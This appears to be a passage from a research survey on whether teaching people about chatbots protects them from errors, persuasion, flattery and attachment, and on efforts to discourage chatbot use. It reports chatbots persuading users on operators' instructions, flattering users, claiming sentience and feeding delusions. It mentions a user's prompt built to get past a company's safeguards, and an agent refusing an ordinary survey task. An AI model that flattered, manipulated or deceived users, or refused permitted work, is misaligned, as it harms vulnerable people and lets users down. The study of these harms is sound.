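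### General warnings and specific ones

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a short warning, which takes less time than a lesson. They used the line that ChatGPT itself has displayed, including its advice to check important information. They asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Students who saw the warning switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

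These students were wary from the start, so the warning could do little to make them warier. They had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, whereas the Estonian students saw ChatGPT's solution along with the puzzle. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so switching to the AI's diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment shows that a familiar warning didn't change how much advice people took, but not whether they took too much.

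Warning people about particular kinds of question may work better. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, studied 592 Australian adults without a university education. Some watched a short animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, some looked at a set of images on the same subject, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT in various situations. For riskier health questions, the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For less risky questions, neither the images nor the animation had a detectable effect.

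This is the clearest evidence that a brief lesson can make people cautious in some cases and not others. However, the experiment measured what people intended to ask, and someone who intends to see a doctor about chest pain may still ask a language model about it late at night. The experiment also did not test whether people could tell a good answer from a bad one. The lesson taught them to sort questions by risk, which requires no knowledge of tokens and may be much easier than judging answers.

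Chiang and Yin's successful text seems to have had a similar advantage, since it described a specific condition, unfamiliar data, under which the AI performed worse. A person who knows this can doubt the AI's answers on such data and keep using the others. Someone who learns only that ChatGPT makes mistakes can't tell which answers to check.

### Changing the chatbot instead

Developers can give users better clues about which answers to doubt. Kim and colleagues tested several such clues with 308 American adults. They chose factual questions that most people get wrong, then varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. The last two columns of the table show the formula applied to their results.

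| The answer came with | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | M if 50% are wrong | M if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 78.2% | 32.8% | 55.5% | 37.3% |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 52.3% | 27.9% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 47.4% | 30.8% |
| Both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 48.5% | 25.8% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, while sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Chatbots usually explain their answers already, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers by about 6 percentage points and under-reliance on right ones by about 2. These gains are modest, but unlike the Estonian lesson, sources reduced mistakes whether the model was often or rarely wrong.

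The benefit of sources depends on their quality and on how readers use them. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but some chatbots still give links that don't work. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Some people took the presence of links as a sign of credibility, so a chatbot that attached irrelevant links to its wrong answers could make those answers more convincing.

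People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One of the contradictory explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Several participants divided the two numbers and saw that the share was about half.

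Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight such contradictions. This would probably help most with long answers, where people are likely to miss them. It would need care, because Chen found that people turn against contradictory answers even when the conclusion is right. Highlighting the two conflicting sentences would let readers check them, whereas a label such as "unreliable" might just lower their trust in the whole answer.

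Developers could also have chatbots express uncertainty, by writing "I'm not sure" or marking doubtful passages. Kim and colleagues note that some of these signals have helped people rely on models appropriately and others haven't. The signals can help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. A chatbot that hedged every sentence would make people doubt right and wrong answers alike, as a poorly taught lesson would.

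Other changes prevent errors before the user sees them. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* describes a study in which researchers wrote 300 medical queries, each with one made-up detail, such as a fictitious disease. Chatbots often described the invented diseases as if they were real. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt cut these errors dramatically, although a one-line warning to medical students had made no difference.

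Making the model more accurate can also reduce mistakes more than teaching does. In the table based on the Estonian experiment, untaught students misjudge 37.5% of answers when the model is wrong half the time and 22.8% when it is wrong one time in ten. A four-minute text could not plausibly reduce mistakes that much. However, those students would still reject 19% of the right answers, and a more accurate model would not change that unless they came to trust it more.

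### Whose job it is to prevent mistakes

Critics of AI literacy object that it makes users responsible for faults that companies built into their products. A company that can point to a school course has less reason to fix its chatbot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that researchers and developers should make over-reliance a central concern when they study and release language models. That would leave much of the work to the people who make the models.

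Companies have a motive to leave the problem to users. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, James O'Donnell reports that AI companies have removed medical disclaimers from their products. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-AI interaction at MIT, told him that removing the disclaimers may be one way to win users' trust, and that it increases usage. Judging by the experiment with medical students, the disclaimers may not have protected many people, but their removal still suggests that companies competing for users may not volunteer reasons to doubt their products.

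Teaching everyone would also take a lot of time. A two-hour workshop for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would take 2.4 billion hours, while a change to the product can reach all of them within days. Valdemar Danry, an MIT researcher, says in MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that education on the benefits and drawbacks of language models will have to be continuous because the field is changing so quickly.

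This objection is a good reason not to accept lessons as a substitute for better products, but a weaker reason not to teach at all. Users can judge how much checking an answer deserves because they know why they asked. A chatbot can't always do this, since it often lacks the information to distinguish someone about to take a drug from someone who is only curious about the dose. Schools also can't wait for companies to act, because teachers have students now and no say in whether future models show their sources.

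Some product changes also depend on users. More than half the people in Kim's experiment ignored every link they were given. Teaching people to open a link before relying on an answer would make the links more useful, and good links would make that lesson easier to follow. None of these experiments combined a lesson with a change to the chatbot, so it is unknown how much each would add to the other.

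## Does teaching protect against persuasion, flattery and attachment?

A chatbot can talk someone into a donation, praise a bad business plan or become a lonely man's closest companion without making a factual error. Lessons about wrong answers mainly advise people to look things up, which helps little in these cases. Experiments give fairly good evidence that a short game or warning makes people harder to persuade, at least for the next few minutes. The evidence on flattery and attachment is thinner and less encouraging.

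### A game about training

In December 2025 Fan and colleagues tested whether LLMimic, their game about how developers train a model, makes people harder to persuade. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to play it or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots, which tailored their messages to the person's demographic details. The table shows how many people did what the chatbot tried to persuade them to do.

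| The chatbot's aim | Watched the video | Played LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to Save the Children | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Money for no stated cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| A booking at a "Featured" hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

Fan and colleagues report that playing the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.045). Odds are the share of people persuaded divided by the share not persuaded, so this doesn't mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. In the table, the share persuaded is 11 percentage points lower among players. Averaging the differences within the three scenarios reduces this to about 9 points. More of the players happened to meet the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, which persuaded few people in either group.

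The result could easily be a fluke. The p-value of 0.045 comes from a model that adjusts for education, experience with AI and similar factors, while a direct comparison of the two totals gives about 0.06. The effect wasn't significant in any single scenario. Fan and colleagues also told participants that no real money would leave their accounts and asked them to act as if it would. Some of those who gave would probably have kept the money if it had been real.

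If the game works, it may be because players saw and practised persuasive tactics, rather than because they learned how language models work. In the pretraining stage, they saw examples of manipulative language. In instruction tuning, they produced persuasive messages about losing weight, and in preference training they saw how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. Players who met the same tactics a few minutes later might have recognised them without remembering anything about tokens. Testing a version of the game without the persuasion examples would show how much the mechanics contribute.

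Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 versus 51.4 out of 70), but these ratings didn't predict who gave in, which is unsurprising because self-ratings track knowledge poorly. Players also felt hardly more able than the video group to notice or prevent AI's influence on them. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, so lower trust doesn't explain the difference between them either.

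The argument for teaching depends on people learning to resist manipulation while still accepting good advice. The game seems to have reduced donations to a children's charity as well as payments to a swindler. Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment, because among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot, so the second comparison is weak evidence.

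Their other sign is that players rated the hotel chatbot more truthful and more socially responsible than the video group did. But Fan's own analysis found that the chatbot relied heavily on slanted information and on suggestions that rooms were scarce. Even if players were better at resisting its pitch, rating it more truthful doesn't clearly show that they had become better at judging chatbots.

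### Telling people about motives

A much shorter lesson, a four-sentence warning, had stronger results in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). The warning said that language models aren't always accurate or balanced, that they "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The motives actually belong to whoever wrote the prompt, so people learn a little from the warning about who controls a model and almost nothing about how it works.

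The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Participants rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging at least three messages with the model. The model was instructed to push people with a clear opinion toward the opposite view, and to push people near the middle in a randomly chosen direction.

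Without a warning, views moved by an average of 8.4 points in the direction the model was pushing. The warning reduced this shift by 48.1% (95% interval 37% to 60%). General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

"Cut by half" may overstate the warning's effect. Measured in points rather than percentages, the average reduction was 2.1 out of 8.4, or a quarter. The two calculations weight the studies and topics differently, and neither is obviously the right one. However, people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between, so some of the 8.4 points is not persuasion. The warning may therefore have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than either calculation gives. Either way, the effect is more certain than that of LLMimic, because Orchinik and Rand had nearly twelve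 times as many participants.

In the second experiment, some people also learned exactly which view the model would argue for, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. The model argued openly, so people could probably tell which view it favoured after a message or two. A traveller using the hotel chatbot, however, may never realise that it favours certain hotels, so telling her which ones pay for their position could well matter more.

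By contrast, ChatGPT's standard line about mistakes made no difference to medical students. One possible explanation is that people respond to warnings about motives but not to warnings about errors. This fits the theory on which Orchinik and Rand based their warning, which holds that people resist more when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. But their warning also mentioned mistakes, and it was tested on political opinions rather than diagnoses. An experiment that showed some people only the sentence about errors and others only the sentences about motives would settle the question.

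Telling people that AI wrote a text does much less to protect them against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved people's support by 9.7 points out of 100. This effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, with a 95% interval from about −1.7 to 2.0.

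About 95% of the readers who saw the AI label believed it, but they apparently saw no reason to discount an argument because a machine wrote it. The label also provided no such reason, since it named the author but left out that someone had asked for a one-sided message. The word "expert" may also have offset some distrust.

Other studies of labels have had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than to a human. But such ratings don't show whether the arguments changed people's minds. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed, and cite earlier research in which ratings of political messages didn't reliably match the messages' effects.

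Fan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci's team as evidence that writing assistants that favour one side of an issue can still influence users despite a label about potential bias. A writing assistant suggests the next few words of the user's own essay, so the user may never feel that anyone is arguing with her. Orchinik and Rand's warning, by contrast, came just before an open debate, where it was easy to apply.

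Both teams that reported success measured persuasion straight after the lesson, so nobody knows whether the protection lasts a week. Orchinik and Rand studied questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and leave open whether a warning would make people resist a chatbot that is right. Other researchers have used chatbot conversations to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a warning that halved that effect would do harm.

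The third limit is practical, because a company or campaign that instructs a chatbot to persuade people has no reason to warn them first. Unless the law requires a warning, people will need to know already that chatbots can be instructed this way, which is an argument for teaching it in schools. The lesson is quick to teach and should stay accurate, because operators will be able to instruct models for as long as they sell access to them.

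### When users know about flattery

A user who knows that chatbots flatter can change what she types. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* tested this in its survival exercises, where people discussed their rankings with GPT-4o. All 60 participants watched a short video about sycophancy. Then 32 learned five ways to counter it, including leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence. The other 28 learned general tips for writing prompts.

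The training against sycophancy had a narrow effect. Compared with the other group, the odds that GPT-4o would put a user's wrong item in the same position as the user fell by about three quarters. But the share of wrong items it repeated anywhere in its ranking didn't fall detectably, and people's final rankings were no better. Even the narrow effect is uncertain, because the trained group started with more mirroring on a related measure, which left more room for a decrease. Everyone watched the video on sycophancy, so the experiment can't show the effect of awareness alone.

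The paper suggests that some of the copying isn't flattery. A model continues the text in front of it, and items the user has already mentioned become more likely to appear again. Knowing this helps a user see why she should ask for an independent opinion before she gives her own, preferably in a new conversation.

Such advice doesn't help someone who discusses the same idea with a chatbot for weeks. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations to find out whether a perfectly rational user could become certain of something false. The simulated user starts undecided about a claim. She voices an opinion in each round, and the more strongly she believes a view, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot chooses between two relevant facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing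 towards the truth and otherwise points away from it.

Suppose she believes the chatbot is impartial. Each misleading fact then multiplies her odds on the false claim by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each accurate fact divides them by 1.5. From an even start,

odds on the false claim = 1.5^(misleading facts − accurate facts)

She reaches 99% certainty once she has seen 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, because only 40% of the facts it mentions are misleading.

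Now suppose the chatbot never lies but always picks a fact that supports whatever she has just said, if it has one. When she voices the false claim, it can support her unless both facts are accurate, so it does so with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she voices the truth, it mentions a misleading fact only if both are misleading, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If b is her current belief in the false claim, then

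share of misleading facts = 0.64b + 0.16(1 − b)

This exceeds one half when b is greater than about 0.71. Beyond that point, her confidence in the false claim tends to grow by itself, and checking the facts would not prevent this because every fact she hears is true.

Chandra and colleagues then told the user that the chatbot might flatter her, and she estimated how often it did so while also judging the claim. She became falsely certain much less often than the uninformed user, whatever the rate of flattery. But when the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of its replies, she still became falsely certain more often than with an impartial chatbot. Heavier flattery was less dangerous because she noticed it. When the chatbot could cite only true facts, its flattery was harder to detect, and the extra risk remained at every rate from 20% upwards.

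This is a simulation, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would be misled. The simulated user lacks the protection of talking to friends or reading newspapers, but she also reasons far better than any real person. The simulation does show that a user can understand the chatbot's strategy perfectly and still not know which of its replies to discount.

Real users have had similar trouble. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice and broke off contact with his family. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a great mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them but carried on anyway.

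Some people notice the flattery and don't mind it. One participant in a study that Chandra's team cites said a chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". She would learn nothing new from a lesson on where flattery comes from. To resist the flattery, she would have to want a blunter opinion, which depends more on why she is using a chatbot than on what she knows about chatbots.

### Beliefs about a model's mind

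People who worry about attachment often assume that it comes from misunderstanding what a chatbot is. Harper and Mount both made similar arguments. If they are right, explaining next-word prediction should make people less inclined to believe that chatbots have minds.

Chen and colleagues tested this in the first of their two experiments with short videos. Each of the 470 participants watched the machine video on next-word prediction, a tool video that showed everyday uses, a companion video that suggested models could connect with people socially, or no video. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

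The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings for emotional capacities (2.15 versus 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 versus 4.47), but not for bodily ones such as tiredness. The machine and tool videos didn't change these beliefs. The same pattern appeared in Chen's second experiment.

Spending five minutes learning how models work didn't make people more sceptical that models have minds, probably partly because they were sceptical already. Across all the groups, people rated models' emotional capacities at only 1.75 out of 7. Yet *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of American adults in one national survey said they had used AI for companionship. Some of these people presumably doubt that a chatbot feels anything and enjoy its company anyway.

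The experiment measured beliefs rather than attachment, and people who spend their evenings with a chatbot may hold quite different beliefs from the people in Chen's sample. The results still suggest that a company can strengthen people's belief that a chatbot has a mind more easily than a teacher can weaken it. Using a flawed model may weaken that belief more than an explanation does. In the second experiment, people who had watched the companion or tool video gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities if they had first worked through eight answers by Theta, half of them wrong. Across the whole sample, though, the tasks made no clear difference.

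### Knowing and still responding

The hardest case to reconcile with the argument for teaching predates language models. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

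She almost certainly didn't think someone was listening. Her request for privacy doesn't show that ELIZA had fooled her, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The story shows that people can know what a program is and still confide in it. Whether that harms them depends on what they confide, who can read it and whether they stop confiding in other people.

Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University goes further in *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, arguing that the chat format is persuasive even to users who know better and that education alone can't overcome it. The letter compares AI literacy to the gambling industry's success in steering research and policy away from its own practices and towards people who gamble too much.

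Jutla was responding to a case that Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe in *You're Not Crazy* (2025). Ms. A, a 26-year-old who worked in medicine, reported extensive experience with language models and a firm understanding of how they work, though she had never used a chatbot. After 36 hours without proper sleep, she began using GPT-4o. Over another sleepless night, she became convinced that her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left a digital version of himself for her to find.

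The chatbot told her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions went away with medication. They returned three months later, after she had stopped that medication, restarted a stimulant for attention deficit disorder and again lost sleep. She had also gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, even though she knew from experience what could happen.

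One patient can't show how much protection knowledge usually gives. Her understanding of language models is self-reported, and she had several other risk factors, including depression, the stimulant and a lifelong tendency to what she called magical thinking. The second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, so the chatbot may have played a smaller part than the first transcript suggests. The case shows only that understanding language models doesn't guarantee safety. Pierre and colleagues suggest studying AI literacy as a form of prevention, together with better sleep and breaks from technology. They suspect that seeing a chatbot as a godlike intelligence is a risk factor, and a lesson might change that view of it.

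### What records of delusions show

Larger collections of cases don't show whether well-informed users fare better. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20%. Clinicians who read the accounts found signs of delusions in 102 of them, and in 47 of those the person believed the AI was conscious. The paper doesn't report what the users knew about AI beforehand. The accounts also come only from people who wanted to report harm, so they can't show how common it is.

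A lesson could have challenged the belief in the 47 cases in advance, but the belief may have come from the chatbot. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm and showed signs of delusional thinking. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21% of its messages, and more than 80% of its messages contained signs of sycophancy. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, and a fifteen-minute lesson would have to remain effective throughout those conversations.

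A little knowledge of how chatbots work can even help someone stay attached. One of the 19 users asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another and kept improving it. This works because a model continues the text it receives, as a lesson on next-word prediction explains. Ms. A likewise encouraged GPT-4o to use "magical realism energy", and complained that its successor, GPT-5, was much harder to manipulate.

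Her complaint suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Research cited in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found that GPT-4o did particularly badly in long simulated conversations and that the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. But *DelusionEval*, a test published in August 2026, found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of these conversations, and that newer, larger or "reasoning" models are not consistently better.

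The timing of the illness makes teaching harder still. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found in hospital records that chatbots most often made psychosis worse in patients who were having their first episode. These people usually have no diagnosis yet, so a doctor can't single them out for a lesson beforehand. A lesson for everyone would reach them, but almost no one who took it would need it. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. That share would be about 630,000 of the 900 million people who, according to Morrin and colleagues, were using ChatGPT each week in early 2026.

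Once an episode begins, the user may no longer be able to apply what she has learned. In Morrin's collection, relatives, partners and friends mentioned a loss of insight more often than users did, by 38 percentage points. It might therefore make more sense to teach those people to recognise the signs, such as sleepless nights with a chatbot and talk of a secret mission. None of these studies tried this, and it would miss some of the worst cases, because the most common consequence in the collection was isolation, and an isolated user has fewer people around to notice.

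## Can people be persuaded to stop using chatbots?

People who doubt that lessons can protect against flattery or attachment may prefer to discourage chatbot use, but this assumes that people will listen. Most students say they would obey a ban, but in an experiment with 720 online workers, a direct request not to use AI reduced its use by only about 6 percentage points. Moderators who deleted AI-written answers from websites had more success, though some answers remained.

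### Forms of discouragement

People can discourage chatbot use in at least five ways, which appeal to different motives.

| Form | Example | Why someone might comply |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A survey asks people to answer without AI | Goodwill |
| Moral appeal | A friend says that image generators exploit artists | Conscience |
| Health-style warning | A leaflet says to take chest pain to a doctor, not a chatbot | Concern for oneself |
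| Social norm | Colleagues think it rude to send emails that a chatbot wrote | Wanting others' approval |
| Enforced rule | Moderators delete AI-written answers and suspend accounts | Fear of the penalty |

A rule that nobody enforces works much like a request, even if the syllabus words it strictly. Some teachers prefer to make the request openly. In the podcast interview *Refusing AI*, Maggie Fernandes of the University of Arkansas says she tells her writing students that she would rather they didn't use AI. She also teaches them how to cite it and makes little effort to catch students who use it.

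Any of these forms can apply to all use, to one task or to one group. The petition *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools* covers one group, children from preschool to the end of secondary school. A school that agreed could remove the products it supplies, but it couldn't stop a pupil from using a chatbot on a phone at home. The animation that Ayre's team tested warns about one kind of task, asking risky health questions.

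### The case for refusal

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, a post for the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, University of Washington linguist Emily Bender describes two conversations at a 2025 science fiction convention. The first was with someone whose relatives used ChatGPT to polish their work emails and saw no harm in it because they checked each one before sending it.

Bender suggested telling them that they were losing the chance to learn to write such emails, and to get to know a colleague by asking for help. She also argued that language models push everyone's writing towards the same bland average, which makes it harder for readers to remember who said what. Her third argument was environmental, and cited research by Luccioni and colleagues. They estimated that within weeks or months, running ChatGPT had used more energy than training it, and that writing an answer takes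 about 30 times as much energy as extracting similar text from a source.

The second conversation was with someone who ran a tabletop role-playing game and used an image generator to draw the characters. This person didn't sell the pictures and wouldn't have paid an artist for them. Bender says she probably argued that the generator depended on stolen art, exploited the workers who screen out horrific images, and harmed the environment. Her arguments had no effect until she pointed out that every use strengthens the case for training the next system and building the next data centre.

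Bender doubts that this argument alone persuaded the person, who had chosen to attend her panel and had already heard the other arguments. She also accepts that she won't convince everyone. She wants to make "no" a viable option rather than to ban chatbots completely. She compares this with facial recognition at American airports, which is optional and which she always declines, partly to make it easier for others to do so. She thinks refusal has the most influence now, before AI becomes as hard to avoid as plastic.

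In March 2026 the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an American association for writing teachers, affirmed in its *2026 Resolutions* that students and teachers have a right to refuse generative AI in the writing classroom. Its reasons include exploited labour, environmental damage, the loss of linguistic variety and harm to learning. The CCCC also opposes policing students who use AI, and suggests giving those who refuse it assignments that don't cut them off from class discussion.

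Some refusers also reject the proposal to teach people about AI. In *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), 1,467 signatories pledge not to rewrite their courses to include generative AI for the purpose of "scaffolding AI literacy". Others see knowledge as part of refusal. Megan McIntyre, who directs the writing programme at Arkansas, says in the same interview as Fernandes that for her, refusing means being "really well-informed" about these products and then choosing not to use them. She mostly means ethical and social knowledge.

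The case from cognitive science is also about what universities are for. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025) compare universities' acceptance of AI with their past acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries' arguments. They reject the idea that all students now cheat or need to use AI, and say universities should protect expertise and critical thinking. A statement from Radboud University, where some of the group work, adds that AI cannot produce real academic work. The proofs OpenAI published in October 2026 show that this is no longer true, at least in mathematics. Unlike objections about stolen art or exploited workers, a case for refusal that depends on AI performing badly gets weaker as models improve.

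Those objections also give the strongest reason to prefer discouragement to teaching. Someone who understands chatbots well might use them in ways that preserve her own skills. But teaching does little to reduce the harm that each use does to other people, although an informed user might choose a smaller model or a company that treats its workers better. The main way users can reduce these harms is to use AI less.

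It is harder to show that one person's refusal makes much difference. So many people use chatbots that Bender's argument about data centres depends on refusal spreading, and critics within writing studies doubt that it will spread far enough. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* calls the refusers' concerns valid but argues that resistance alone can't prepare students for a world where AI is already part of communication and work.

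### What students say they would do

Surveys suggest that bans are very effective. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Contractor and Reyes (2026, *Generative AI in Higher Education*) asked 634 students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, how likely they would be to use AI under four policies.

| Policy | Likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 52.5% |
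| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Use allowed with citation | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.4% |

The share of students who say they would be likely to use AI is 39 percentage points lower under a ban than under unrestricted use, a drop of about three quarters. But every student answered questions about all four policies, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson avoided this problem by randomly giving each student a description of only one policy. They surveyed 486 students, according to Urban (2024) in *Featured in The Economist*. Contractor and Reyes report that a ban reduced intended use by 28.9 points in that study.

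Both results are about hypothetical rules. Students filling in a survey don't have an essay due the next morning and may want to seem honest, so their answers may not match what they would do. The Middlebury answers also seem to understate how many students use AI. Only 52.5% said they would be likely to use it if there were no restrictions, yet 82.5% already used it for academic work. Many of the students already using it did so only occasionally, and may not have thought of themselves as "likely" to use it. If so, the 13.4% leaves out some students who would break a ban once or twice a term.

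Students also need to know what the rules are. At Middlebury, where departments and teachers set their own, 19.2% found them unclear. In *Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough*, Bischof (2026) surveyed 151 students on computing-related courses in Hannover, Germany, and found that over half were unsure whether their AI use complied with the rules. But knowing the rules was only weakly to moderately associated with what they did. Most used tools they had found themselves rather than those the university provided, which makes their use harder for the university to see.

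### What people do when asked

The best evidence on whether asking people not to use chatbots works comes from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. They are hard to persuade because a chatbot lets them earn the same money with less effort. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers asked to summarise research abstracts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model.

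Later that year, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to prevent this in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They gave a similar task to 720 workers on another platform, Prolific. Some workers got no request about AI, some got a hint to use their own words, and some were asked directly not to use a language model. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table shows the share of summaries written by AI, as estimated by a program trained to recognise them.

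| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request lowered AI use from 24.4% to 18.6%, averaged across the three columns. The hint had no clear effect. Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut use by more than 40%, but about one worker in six still used AI.

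Asking people to stop may also make them less willing to admit that they haven't. Among workers who faced no obstacle, 15.8% of those who got no request later said they had used ChatGPT, compared with 3.0% of those who got a direct request. The program's estimate of use fell much less, from 27.6% to 24.0%. This pattern didn't appear among workers who couldn't copy and paste, and each group had only about 80 people, so it may be partly chance. But concealment was common across the study, where only 11 of the 31 workers who left strong evidence of AI use admitted it. That evidence included text copied from ChatGPT's buttons and impossibly fast finishes.

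Another drawback of the direct request was that workers who got it included fewer of the abstract's essential keywords in summaries that seemed to be human-written. Worse human writing may not explain all of this difference. AI summaries kept more keywords than human ones, and the request may have reduced the number of AI summaries that the program misclassified as human.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried a more elaborate request in a survey about drones. They told 50 people on Prolific that it was very important to collect the real opinions of real people, then asked them to agree to complete the survey without AI. None of them seemed to use it, compared with 8% of another 50 people who weren't given the request.

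This is weak evidence that the request worked, because 8% of 50 is only four people. Xu and Malkin report a p-value of 0.970 after correcting for the many comparisons in their study. A direct comparison of four people with none gives about 0.12, which still isn't significant. The true rate of AI use after the request could be as high as about 7%. All four suspected users in the other group denied using AI, so questions about past use would have missed them.

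Making AI harder to use can also backfire. In the same study, 83.7% of people who took the ordinary survey on Mechanical Turk seemed to use AI. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for another Mechanical Turk group, the estimate was lower, at 27.5% or more, but 29.4% gave useless answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The records of 13.7% contained no keystrokes, which suggests that these people tampered with the survey's code to get round the restriction. Most of these people probably cared little about the survey, whether or not they could use AI.

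A request not to use AI can sometimes influence the AI as well as the user. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three browser agents, programs that operate websites for a user, to fill in the surveys. Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary survey 21 times and the one with the request 7 times. Gemini refused every time, even without the request. If developers build agents that respect such requests, a website may be able to reduce AI use even among visitors whom the request would not persuade.

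### Guilt about the environment

A moral appeal might work better than a request because it gives people a reason to stop. In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested one with nine college students. Their browser extension showed how much energy and water each student's ChatGPT messages used, in units such as hours of light from a bulb and cups of water. After every seven messages, a pop-up suggested taking a break.

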